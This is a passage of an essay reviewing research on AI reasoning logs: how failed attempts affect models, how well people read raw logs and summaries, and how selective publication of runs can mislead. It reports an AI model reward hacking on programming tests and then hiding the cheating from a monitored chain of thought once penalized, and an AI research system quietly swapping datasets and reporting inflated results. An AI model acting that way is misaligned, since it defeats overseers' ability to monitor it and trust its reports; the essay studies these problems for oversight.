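Blocking attention is an imprecise way to measure how sentences in a log affect each other. Across the 20 logs, Bogdan and colleagues found that its results correlated only weakly with those from replacing sentences, at 0.20 on average. They expected some difference, since blocking attention measures direct effects and replacement also includes indirect ones. Still, when "so" or "therefore" links a failure to the next idea in a log, readers should treat the connection as plausible but untested, as Nisbett and Wilson advised for people's accounts of their own reasons.

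### What false paths do to the model

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan et al., 2025) labels every sentence that 15 models wrote while solving 100 mathematical problems. Tentative exploration made up 9% to 14% of the tokens from reasoning models with open logs. It made up under 1% of the final answers from reasoning models that hide their logs, so users who see only the answer see almost none of the search.

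A model's failed attempts stay in its context as it continues reasoning. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) studied whether this does harm in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*. They collected 16 logs per question from each of ten models and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn every log into a diagram of steps, with abandoned attempts marked. They then calculated the fraction of steps in abandoned attempts. Among logs for the same question, those with a lower fraction were more often correct. This held for all ten models in both mathematics and science.

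That could just mean that a model makes more failed attempts when it's struggling. To test whether the failed attempts cause errors, the researchers edited logs that had ended in a wrong answer, 80 from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b. They cut each log at the end of a failed attempt and let the model continue. Then they did the same with the failed attempt deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

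| Model and failed attempt edited | Attempt kept | Attempt deleted | Summary in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek R1, last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting a failed attempt raised accuracy by roughly 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed attempts bias what the model does next, and that models don't fully "unsee" their mistakes after they backtrack.

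I think the size of this effect is doubtful, because deleting the attempt also takes the model back to an earlier point in the log. All these logs had ended in wrong answers, and a log that is going wrong tends to get harder to correct. With nothing deleted, DeepSeek R1 recovered 21% of the time when the log was cut off after the first failed attempt, but only 10% of the time when it was cut off after the last. Going back might have helped even if the deleted passage had been sensible. Ruling this out would require also deleting successful passages of the same length, and making the same edits to logs that had ended correctly.

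The last two columns allow a fairer comparison, since both versions go back to the same point and differ only in whether they include the summary. For DeepSeek R1, adding the summary made little difference. For gpt-oss-120b, it lowered the score by about 7 points at the first failed attempt and 2 at the last. So in at least one setting, a brief mention of a failure was enough to do harm. The model did not do better with the summary in any of the four settings, which is surprising if you think of a failed attempt as a warning.

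What the model does after a false path may also matter. Li and colleagues used 500 logs from five open models to predict which answers were correct. Wrong answers were more common when exploration took up a larger share of the log. But correct answers were more common when the model followed exploration by reviewing its progress or analysing the problem again, and less common when it went straight to checking or answering. They pooled different problems, so hard problems may have caused both the exploration and the errors. The result still fits the idea that a failure is useful only if the model stops to work out what it means.

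The harm that false paths do to the model is a reason to keep them in the log for later readers. If an abandoned attempt made a wrong answer more likely, a log without it omits part of how the model reached that answer. The model may not acknowledge this influence, since an idea may still be affecting what it writes after it says it has dropped the idea.

### Learning from failed attempts

The evidence is more favourable for including failed attempts in training data. *Learn From Failure* (2024), a post on the software company Neptune's blog by one of the researchers involved, describes an experiment on proving theorems in intuitionistic propositional logic, a simple system that doesn't assume every statement is either true or false. Collections of proofs for training models contained only correct ones. The researchers also trained language models on records of trial and error. The post reports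 "substantial improvements" but gives no figures.

The post's explanation is that a model trained only on successful proofs never learns when to abandon an approach and backtrack. The researcher also believes that much of o1's ability to check its own work and backtrack comes from training data that includes failed attempts, but OpenAI's methods aren't public.

These results don't really conflict with those of Feng and colleagues. During training, a model can learn from thousands of failures what a hopeless approach looks like, but while solving a particular problem, it may build on the false statements in a single failed attempt. The training experiment ran into a similar difficulty on very hard theorems, where the record of failed attempts became too long for the model to read. *Learn From Failure* suggests that models will need summaries in such cases.

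There is little evidence on how a record of failures affects an agent that reads it, and the findings are mixed. In the comparison from *The Last Human-Written Paper*, the record's only visible effect was to keep an agent close to the published method. This could prevent a lot of wasted effort or stop the agent from trying something that would have worked.

A developer who wants accurate answers therefore has some reason to remove or shorten the failed attempts that the model rereads. But on a long project, this could discard an idea that the model needs later. Feng and colleagues tested questions with known answers, where a model that loses a useful idea can usually find it again. An automatic rule for deleting failed attempts might well have removed the solution that Claude went back to in Knuth's account. A safer rule would remove failed attempts from what the model rereads but keep them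 in a file that it can search.

The failure can still be kept in the archive. Storing the complete log adds no work for the model, and it preserves material for training and for experiments in which researchers remove a step and run the model again. An agent that rereads its progress file needs it to be short, but someone investigating the agent later needs it to be complete, so it would be better to keep two files.

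The archive would also have to record what the model could see at each stage. Suppose the treasurer's agent deletes its notes on the refund before it turns to the 19th. If the archive puts those notes back in their original place, readers would wrongly think the agent could still see the number 45 when it thought of multiples of nine, even though every word in the archive is authentic. A line giving the time of the deletion would prevent this.

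## Experiments on how well people read raw logs and summaries

An archive of complete logs is useful to people only if they can read it. Researchers have tested whether readers can follow a log, whether it helps them catch a wrong answer, and which format they like best. A format that does well on one of these tests can do badly on another.

### Which sentence mattered

A reader of the treasurer's log will probably conclude that the £45 refund made the agent think of multiples of nine. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested how well people make such judgements.

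The researchers used logs that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote while solving 15 school-level word problems. They picked a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, kept the rest of the log and had the model write the target again. If the new version meant something different, they counted the target as depending on the deleted sentence. A language model scored the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept only cases that scored 2 or lower or 8 or higher. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random variation between runs couldn't cause a difference.

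Then 80 people with university degrees each answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the log up to the target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Readers had to pick the one whose deletion changed the target, while deleting any of the other three did not. As a hint, they also saw the start of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion. Random guessing would get 25% right.

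In one question, James runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week, and the model has to find his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." These are the four options:

- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: a plan to start by understanding the components

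The right answer is C, though B looks like the obvious choice because it's the only one that contains the number. The model could still get the 60 metres from the question when the researchers deleted B, but when they deleted C, it wrote a planning sentence instead, beginning "So first, maybe I should find".

The readers got 29% of the questions right on average, and the best of them got 48%. Their education, their experience with AI and the time they spent on a question made no significant difference. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the readers chose the same option, but that option was right only 40% of the time. Readers scored 38% on DeepSeek's logs and 21% on Qwen's. The score on Qwen's logs is below chance, which suggests that the readers' usual reading habits misled them there.

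I don't think readers misunderstood the logs as badly as the scores suggest. The deletion test finds sentences that the model can't replace, which may differ from the sentences it used. The model may well have taken the 60 metres from B when B was there. Also, when a model always chooses the most probable token, a tiny change can switch it to a different sentence that was almost as likely. Bogdan and colleagues avoided this problem by generating about 100 continuations for each sentence.

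In another question, a model works out the price of 16 glasses and then writes "Wait, is that right?" That sentence depended on the first one in the log, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model went straight to the total. Most readers thought the sentence depended on a calculation instead. This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to shorten a log safely, because an editor would probably cut "Okay, let's see." first, on the reasonable assumption that it did nothing.

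### Notes that help a model and notes that people like

Raw logs may be hard to follow because developers train models to reach right answers, and the logs only have to help the model do that. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared what is useful to a model with what people find clear.

Their questions were about who worked where and when. One lists a man's jobs and asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. The researchers trained four small models on such questions with different kinds of notes. One set was raw notes from DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o-mini used those notes to write two more sets, one of summaries and one of explanations. For the last set, a program filled in a short template with the time relation and the fact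 that answers the question.

Training on R1's raw notes gave the most accurate answers for three of the four models. But when 100 people rated the notes, with 25 people for each kind, the raw ones came last. On a scale of 1 to 5, they scored 3.46 for whether readers could follow each step without confusion. The summaries scored 4.54 and the template notes 4.84. Readers rated the mental demand of the raw notes at 4.65, compared with 2.87 for the summaries. (The paper calls these figures medians, but whole-number ratings don't have a median of 3.46, so they are presumably means.)

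The readers also rated whether the notes had "no major gaps or missing reasoning steps". They rated the summaries as more complete (4.54) than the raw notes (3.33), even though the summaries left out more of the steps. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiment, shows that the summarizing model was instructed to use fewer than 100 words.

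These ratings measure only readers' impressions, since nobody had to find a mistake or predict what the model would do next. The questions were also simple enough that long notes must have seemed pointless. People who need to understand a hard proof might be more patient with long notes.

### Judging whether an answer is right

A better test of a log is whether it helps people reject wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Few of the graduates could have solved these problems alone. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

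There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers, another also saw R1's raw log, and a third saw a summary of the log. For each answer, the fourth group read a supporting argument that another model had written afterwards, and the fifth read arguments for and against. The table gives percentages.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
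|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Raw log | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the log | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who read the raw log accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 41.9% with the raw log and 47.3% without it. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that raw logs persuade people without informing them, and that people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right.

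People who read the raw log also did somewhat better than those who read the summary, but this is weak evidence that the raw log is more useful. With about 200 judgements in each group, a difference of 4 points could easily be due to chance, and so could the 7-point advantage of the raw log over no log. All the groups scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

After each question, readers also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Only 56.5% of the responses about raw logs were positive, compared with 83% for the argument written afterwards, even though that argument wasn't a record of R1's reasoning. People seem to treat a clear justification as an account of what happened.

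When readers found a raw log helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were correct. Palod and colleagues didn't record why readers found a log unhelpful. Abandoned attempts may have made them suspicious, but length or difficult algebra could just as well have put them off. Suspicion of abandoned attempts would have been sensible, because Feng and colleagues found that logs with a larger share of abandoned steps less often reached a correct answer.

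Finding exactly where a log goes wrong is harder. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people short pieces of reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats, including plain steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. The researchers had planted one error in some of the pieces, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

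Readers located 95.5% of the planted errors in the plain steps, compared with 57.1% in the format with a plan. They wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the correct texts with plain steps and 19.2% of those with a plan. Yet slightly more people preferred the format with a plan (26%) than the plain steps (22%).

This is mildly encouraging for raw logs, which also lack headings and plans, but the texts were only about four steps long. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the experiment, so the difference in false alarms comes to a handful of readers at most. Each reader also saw all six formats of the same problem, and a correct version could have given away the error in another. One of the other formats was an ordinary chain of steps with a note of how often the model had reached that answer. Readers found only 73.2% of the errors in it, although its reasoning had much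 the same form as the plain steps, so it is hard to attribute the 95.5% to plainness alone.

The readers also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Readers who can't agree on this step in a text with four steps are unlikely to agree on it in a log with hundreds.

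Missing steps may be especially hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested readers on flawed chains of reasoning and found that they rarely detected errors of omission. One possible explanation in the paper is that people fill in unstated premises, as they do in ordinary conversation. Readers who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as readers of a sound chain did. This is a problem for abridged logs, because a reader who doesn't notice a missing step has no reason to ask for the full log.

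None of these studies compares readers of a log that includes its abandoned attempts with readers of the same log without them. Palod and colleagues' comparison of the raw log with a summary comes closest, but a summary also changes the wording and length. Researchers could delete only the abandoned attempts, give the two versions to different groups, and ask both groups to judge the answer, explain the method and predict how the model would do on a similar problem.

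### Showing a log as a diagram

Raw text is only one way to display a complete log. ReTrace, a tool by Felder and colleagues, divides a log into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking or revising it, and settling on a final answer. Readers first see a one-sentence summary of each phase, and can click on a phase to see its parts and click again to read the model's exact words.

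A study with 18 people compared two layouts, one with nested boxes and one with a timeline, with plain scrolling text. Each person saw three logs from DeepSeek R1, on a word problem, a reading exercise and a logic puzzle, each in a different display. The order varied between participants.

People wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with either diagram, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2 compared with 1 for plain text. They rated the work as easier with the timeline and less demanding with the boxes. Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the diagrams. One compared the raw text to "a book without chapters", and another said they missed things in a raw log because "I just give up on reading it".

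The diagrams showed people how much of the model's work was checking and revising, which they had overlooked in the text. These steps made up most of two of the three logs, and as much as 88% of the log for the reading exercise. Readers of the plain text misjudged the share by a median of 14.6 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for users of the diagrams. The diagrams displayed the share, so their users' accuracy is to be expected, but several people said they were surprised by how often the model went back over the same work. Knowing how often this happens is useful when deciding whether to pay for long reasoning.

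The diagrams helped little on other measures. People took about as long with them as with the text. When asked where the model became confident of its answer, 13 of the 18 were right with the boxes, 11 with the text and 8 with the timeline. They judged whether the answer was correct almost perfectly in every format, because the problems were easy enough to check without a log. The study therefore doesn't show whether a diagram would help people who can't solve the problem themselves, like the readers in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

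### How long it takes to read 100,000 tokens

Most of these experiments used short logs, but a log from a long task can run to 100,000 tokens or more. If a token is about three-quarters of an English word, that is 75,000 words. Reading them would take a little over five hours at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for silent reading.

Five hours is too low an estimate for most logs because it assumes the reading speed for ordinary prose, and few people read algebra or program code that quickly. At 100 words a minute, the same log would take twelve and a half hours. The estimate also leaves out any time for checking. Levy's participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question about a single target sentence. If the log's sentences average 15 words, it has 5,000 of them, and answering one such question about each would take about 73 hours. A reader who did no better than Levy's participants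 would still get most of the answers wrong.

The length of the logs may also have affected the results of the experiment with exam problems. Palod and colleagues expected the eight problems to take about 20 minutes, or two and a half minutes each. In that time, a person can read about 600 words, or 800 tokens. Reasoning models often write several thousand tokens on problems this hard, so many people in the raw log group probably skimmed. If so, the 60.4% measures how useful a log is to someone who skims it, and careful readers might do better.

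A long log may be worth keeping even if nobody reads it from start to finish, because people can search it, as an investigator searches a bank's records for a particular payment. Someone who suspects that the treasurer's agent altered an entry on the 12th can search for that date in seconds. The search will fail if the model never wrote the search term, or wrote it in another language.

### Notes in mixed or unreadable language

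Models sometimes write logs that are hard both to read and to search. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, mainly by rewarding right answers, without first giving it examples of readable reasoning. In its paper on the two models, DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, such as English and Chinese, within a single log.

For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. If that language was English, a 1,000-word chain with 900 English words would score 0.9. DeepSeek found that the reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but kept it because people prefer chains they can read.

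Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) looked at 14 reasoning models and found that, apart from Claude, they often wrote partly illegible reasoning and then gave a readable answer. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions. When Jose made models answer using only the legible parts, their accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that the illegible passages helped them reach their answers. However, when a model answered the same question several times, its more legible attempts were no more or less likely to be right. Editing out these passages as gibberish may therefore remove part of the reasoning, but nobody can tell from the text which part.

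In 2026, OpenAI reported nearly empty reasoning chains from GPT-6 Astra. These raised the opposite problem, since a blank log takes little time to read but readers can't learn from it how the model reached its answer.

### Why a reward for readable notes can backfire

Rewarding models for writing clear reasoning logs may make the logs easier to read, but it may not change how the models reach their answers, because the reward depends only on the text.

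Suppose a developer trains the treasurer's agent with a reward for calm, well-organized notes. The line "that's it. Wait, no" would lower the reward, so the agent would learn not to write it. It might learn to check the refund before drawing a conclusion, which would be an improvement. Or it might jump to the same conclusion as before and write down only the corrected version. The reward would be the same either way, and the treasurer couldn't tell from the notes which the agent had done.

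Bhambri and colleagues also showed that a model's notes can be clear without giving the reason for its answer. They trained small models on notes that cited the wrong fact but ended with the right answer. Asked about the man at Haigazian University, a small Llama model then wrote that it needed to use his job at the Royal Air Force College Cranwell in February 1959. That job can't be the reason for the model's answer, the History Museum of Armenia, which was correct.

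Models trained on wrong notes weren't less accurate on these questions either. The Llama model got 45.6% right after training on wrong notes, 39.6% after training on correct ones and 44.7% after training without any notes. It had apparently learned to write notes in the required form and to find the answer in some other way. This was an extreme case, because no developer would deliberately train a model on wrong notes, and the questions were easy enough to answer without notes. But the same thing could happen if a model were rewarded only for the form of its notes.

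In experiments that OpenAI published in 2025, a model in training learned to cheat on programming tasks by making tests pass without solving the problem, and its notes often described the plan. When the researchers penalized notes that a monitoring model had flagged, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the penalty made the notes look better but removed the evidence that the developers needed.

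The danger depends on what the reward covers. A model can satisfy DeepSeek's language reward by writing the same reasoning in English, so that reward should do less harm than one for sounding confident or well behaved. It could still make a model less likely to write down a useful intermediate step that it would have put in another language. DeepSeek's slight loss of performance is consistent with this, though the company didn't establish the cause.

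Developers have handled the conflict in different ways. DeepSeek trained R1's notes for readability and showed them to users. OpenAI said its policy for o1 was to leave such preferences out of the notes and give users a summary. Bhambri and colleagues describe OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models as also producing a chain of thought for the model and a separate summary for people. Anthropic uses a separate model to write summaries, but that doesn't show how much it trains the notes themselves.

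It seems better to keep the model's notes separate from the summary written for readers, even though outsiders then have to rely on the summary. Developers can make the summary as clear as they like without giving the model an incentive to tidy its notes. Bhambri and colleagues recommend the same separation because the notes that worked best in training were the ones people found hardest to read.

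### What summaries leave out

Bhambri and colleagues limited summaries to 100 words. For a 100,000-token log, that limit would allow one word for every 750 words in the log. The summarizer would have to omit nearly everything, so its instructions would largely determine what a reader learns. The researchers asked for "key events and outcomes". False paths have no outcome in the usual sense, so a model that follows these instructions well would probably leave most of them out.

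*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) went much further. The reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was too long for participants to read, so the researchers had a model rewrite it as three short paragraphs, each giving a different reason for the final decision. They also told the model to write a first-person narrative, avoid the past tense, and write "as if you are figuring things out in the moment".

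So participants read a justification that imitated live thinking. It contained only reasons that supported the decision, and it could mention an option Gemini had rejected only if that helped make the case. The study may be a good guide to how people react to the polished "reasoning" that many products display. But its finding that reasoning increases trust may not hold for raw logs, where readers might see the model change its mind several times.

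The study also used a brief version, which a model made by cutting the original off after the first adequate piece of reasoning and editing it slightly for fluency. This kept more of the original wording, but the treasurer's log, cut the same way, might well stop at "Refund of 45 on the 12th, that's it", and she would change an entry that was already right.

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, readers who said they knew the solution to a problem straight away judged answers better with a summary than with the raw log, getting 79% right compared with 64%. Readers who thought they might solve the problem with more time did better with the raw log, getting 62% right compared with 52% with a summary. These subgroups were small, so the figures may not replicate. But the pattern makes sense, because an expert needs only a reminder of the method, while someone working through the problem needs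 the steps.

None of these studies recorded which steps, doubts and abandoned attempts were missing from each summary. Researchers could easily do this with an open model by comparing each summary with its raw log line by line. We know that summaries are easier to read and can mislead, but not how often they leave out something a reader would have wanted to know.

### Linking a summary to the raw log

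One compromise is to keep the raw log and add a short index in which each entry points to the passage it describes. For the treasurer's log, the index might look like this:

> In sentences 1–4, the model looked for a duplicate £90 entry and gave up. In sentences 5–8, it blamed the £45 refund, then withdrew that explanation. In sentences 9–14, it checked for swapped digits and found the deposit of the 19th.

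She can read this in ten seconds. If she wonders why the agent withdrew its claim about the refund, she has four sentences to read. The index doesn't list the refund as the source of the idea about swapped digits, because nobody has tested whether it was. Given Levy's results, it would be wise to leave such connections out of an index or mark them as guesses.

ReTrace builds this kind of record automatically. A program first splits the log into numbered steps. A language model then groups the steps and writes the labels and summaries, referring to the steps only by number, and the program puts the original wording back in. The language model therefore can't accidentally reword the log, and a mistake in a summary leaves the original text intact.

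ReTrace can still mislabel a passage. In an example from Felder and colleagues, a model works out that a girl needs $5 more to buy a wallet, then repeats the calculation and gets $5 again. ReTrace labels the repetition "Correction", which its own scheme defines as fixing an assumption or a calculation. Someone who read only the labels would think the model had made a mistake, and would have to open the passage to see that it hadn't.

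However, readers often don't open the passage. In an early trial of the tool, one expert looked at the summaries first and then "would just not click the other small boxes". Skipping them is a sensible way to save time, but it leaves a false path missing from the index almost as well hidden as one an editor has deleted. Missing steps are also the errors readers are worst at noticing.

This risk would be smaller if every sentence of the log belonged to some entry, which a program can check, and if abandoned attempts had their own entries, however short. ReTrace already has labels for trying an alternative and for abandoning an approach, so a reader could search for these attempts. An index for long tasks should also link distant passages. ReTrace groups only consecutive steps, so on its own it wouldn't link exploration 30, where Claude returned to an old solution, to the exploration that produced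 it.

The index takes little work to make compared with the hours it can save, and anyone who distrusts it can write another from the same log. It is still unclear how much it adds to a reader's judgement. Felder and colleagues showed that people find a linked record easier to use and describe the model's strategy better with it, but none of these studies compared a linked record with an ordinary summary on problems where readers couldn't tell on their own whether the answer was right.

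For now, customers of the large American developers can build such an index for a progress file, but not for a closed model's chain of thought.

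## Selective publication of logs and ways to detect it

An index linked to the raw log would let the treasurer find any step her agent took in that run, but not steps from other attempts whose logs she never received. Anyone who has the original log can detect abridgement by comparing it with the published version. That comparison can't detect run selection, which leaves every published log intact.

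### Why one complete log isn't enough

Suppose a developer gives a model a hard problem whose answer is difficult to check. Each try has a 5% chance of ending in a false success, meaning a wrong answer with a convincing log. In 20 independent tries, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one occurs, the developer can publish its log in full, including every abandoned approach, and it will look the same as if the model had run only once.

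A convincing log is weaker evidence that a model can solve a problem if the developer picked it from many tries. Suppose a reader thinks there's an even chance that the model can solve the problem, that it would succeed in 60% of tries if it can, and that it would still produce a convincing log in 5% of tries if it can't. If she knows there was only one try, a convincing log should raise her estimate to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.05), or about 92%. But a developer who makes 20 tries and publishes the most convincing log will almost always have a convincing one if the model can solve the problem, and will have one 64% of the time if it can't. The same log should then raise her estimate only to 1/(1 + 0.64), or about 61%.

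A reader who can check the answer, for instance because a computer has verified the proof, doesn't need to worry that it's false, but she still can't tell from the log how often the model succeeds.

The 64% figure assumes the tries are independent, which is rarely quite true of one model working on one problem. A model that misunderstands the question may make the same mistake repeatedly. False successes would then cluster, so the chance of getting at least one would be lower, but several wrong runs might give the same answer.

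Developers can select problems as well as runs. In the companion paper on the unit distance problem by Alon and colleagues, Daniel Litt observes that AI's best autonomous mathematics has come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Wood notes in the same paper that a published success leaves out AI's false claims of a proof, and that many mathematicians know about these claims only from personal experience. She also expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one. Selecting which runs to publish does the most harm when this is the case.

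### Eleven attempts at one problem

*Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes eleven runs of one unnamed model on a problem that Naskręcki had submitted to FrontierMath. Naskręcki wrote the undated report with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using material from Epoch AI.

The answer to the problem is a large whole number, and the official solution has seven steps. Each of the eleven runs started from scratch. One found all seven steps and the correct answer. The other ten scored an average of 2.2 out of 7, with half a point for each step they partly found. Five of them wrote programs that would have given wrong answers, three guessed by extrapolating from small cases, and two answered zero.

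A reader with only the log of the correct run would see a model work through seven difficult steps. She would need the logs of the other ten runs to learn that it usually ran into trouble at the third step. The model's expressions of doubt wouldn't show her that the success was unusual, because it called its answer "our best guess" in the correct run and was similarly unsure in the wrong ones.

The three extrapolated guesses were all 6.4% to 6.8% too high. Someone who published only those logs could present them as three independent runs with nearly the same result.

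Even with all eleven results, the model's true success rate is uncertain, since one success in eleven is statistically compatible with any rate from under 1% to about 41%. Naskręcki numbers the wrong runs from 1 to 10 and calls the correct one "Final", without explaining the name. If someone kept running the model until it got the answer right, one in eleven would tend to overstate its success rate.

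Because the report lists every run, readers can also catch its mistakes. Naskręcki gives the six runs that submitted code a mean score of 3.4, but the scores in his table average 4.0. The lower figure is the mean for the five that failed, so the calculation omitted the successful run.

### An audit of AI research systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for selective reporting in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that can run experiments and write papers without human help. They invented a task the systems couldn't have seen in training, which was to predict whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, such as containing an even number of squares.

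They looked for four faults:

- choosing easy datasets to test a method on
- letting test data leak into training
- reporting whichever measure of accuracy looks best
- trying several methods on the test data and reporting the one that does best

The last of these is run selection within a single project. Machine learning researchers normally set aside some data for one final test. If they use it to choose between methods, the chosen method's score will be partly due to luck.

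To see whether the systems chose in this way, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects. The candidates ranked in the same order on training and test results. The researchers then reversed the order of the test results, so that the candidate with the worst training results had the best test result, and changed nothing else. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked that candidate 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory picked it 10% of the time, up from 1%.

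In some tests, the researchers had deliberately made 30% of the test labels wrong, so even a perfect method should score only about 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in one run and 97% in another. The researchers unexpectedly found that, rather than training on the test data, it had replaced the dataset with a smaller or artificial one, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a reviewer could detect the four faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reviewer judged the projects from the paper alone, and also from the paper with its logs and code. The table gives percentages.

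| Fault | Correct, paper alone | Correct, with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | 57.5 | 72.5 | 42 |
| Leaked test data | 45.5 | 80.0 | 22 |
| Misused measures | 49.0 | 73.5 | 29 |
| Selected results | 53.5 | 70.0 | 27 |
| All four | 51.4 | 74.0 | 30 |

The paper alone was almost useless for finding faults. The logs and code helped a great deal, but the reviewer received both together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the logs contributed. The reviewer was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions on what to look for, so the results may not apply to human reviewers. Because some faults were rare, the researchers planted them by hand and altered the logs to match, which could have made them easier to spot than real ones.

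False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than they were here. Suppose that 10 out of 100 submitted papers report selected results. The reviewer caught 67% of such projects when it had the logs and code, so it would flag about 7 of the 10, but also about 24 of the 90 sound papers. A flag would be a reason to look more closely at a paper, but poor grounds for rejecting it.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code for research by AI systems. This should help reviewers detect selection within a project, because they can compare all the candidates in the log with the paper. It wouldn't help if a researcher ran the whole system 20 times and submitted only the best project with its complete log.

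### Publishing research with its failed branches

Several proposals from 2026 would make failed attempts part of the publication. *The Last Human-Written Paper* proposes an agent-native research artifact, a folder with four parts: the claims and the reasoning behind them, the code, the results, and a branching record of what the researchers tried. The record has an entry for each dead end, with the idea, how it failed, and what the researchers learned.

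The proposal includes several tests, all on AI agents, and another model judged the first two. Agents correctly answered 81% of questions about failed attempts using the artifact and 16% using a conventional write-up and code, which is unsurprising because the write-up hardly mentioned the failures. Their success rate at reproducing published experiments was 64% with the artifact and 57% with the write-up and code, but this advantage probably came mainly from the artifact's fuller technical details.

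The most relevant test compared one agent that had a record of failures with one that didn't, on five open-ended machine learning tasks. The agent with the record made a useful start sooner on all five and finished ahead on three. On one task, it adopted a good idea after 9 minutes, while the other agent took more than six hours to notice the same idea. On another, the agent without the record tried an approach, abandoned it, and tried it again five and a half hours later, apparently because it had forgotten that the approach had failed.

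On the two tasks where the agent with the record lost, it kept to the approaches it had read about, while the agent without the record found a better design or worked longer on a single one. An older, weaker model did better with the record than without it on both tasks. A list of past failures may therefore help most when the model reading it can produce few good approaches on its own.

A model writes these artifacts from the original transcripts, and the format removes hedges and connecting phrases, so the treasurer's "that's it. Wait, no" would probably disappear. For the five tasks, the researchers also removed every attempt that had beaten the reference solution, so that agents couldn't copy those attempts. This made the comparison fairer, but it also shows that a record full of failures can still leave out selected attempts.

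In the same project, an automatic auditor found 83% of 115 planted errors. It caught all 23 claims that relied on an approach the record listed as a dead end, but only 5 of 23 experiments that were supposed to support a claim missing from the artifact. Someone who deleted a claim after getting an unwelcome result might leave behind an experiment like that. *The Last Human-Written Paper* suggests finding these cases with a simple program that checks every experiment against the list of claims.

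*XScientist* (2026) describes a research system that exports a similar record, including bugs and discarded branches. The paper's reason for including them is that someone who sees only the successful experiment can't know whether the researchers changed their measure of success partway through or dropped an unfavourable comparison. But the record contains only the failures the system saved. A validator checks that the branches connect properly and that the counts add up, but the record would presumably still pass if someone deleted a branch and corrected the counts.

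Visible failures are not good evidence that a record is complete. *The Last Human-Written Paper* suggests showing reviewers whether an artifact contains any dead ends, as a sign that nobody has edited out the failures. But authors who know about this check can include a few harmless dead ends.

### What mathematicians asked of OpenAI

OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September 2026, that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems, but it gave mathematicians few details to judge the claim by. The advisory group in the title, AGMAI, is at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some mathematicians about an advisory board, and they set up this independent group instead. The nine members, who include Wood and Gowers, are unpaid and have no power over what companies do.

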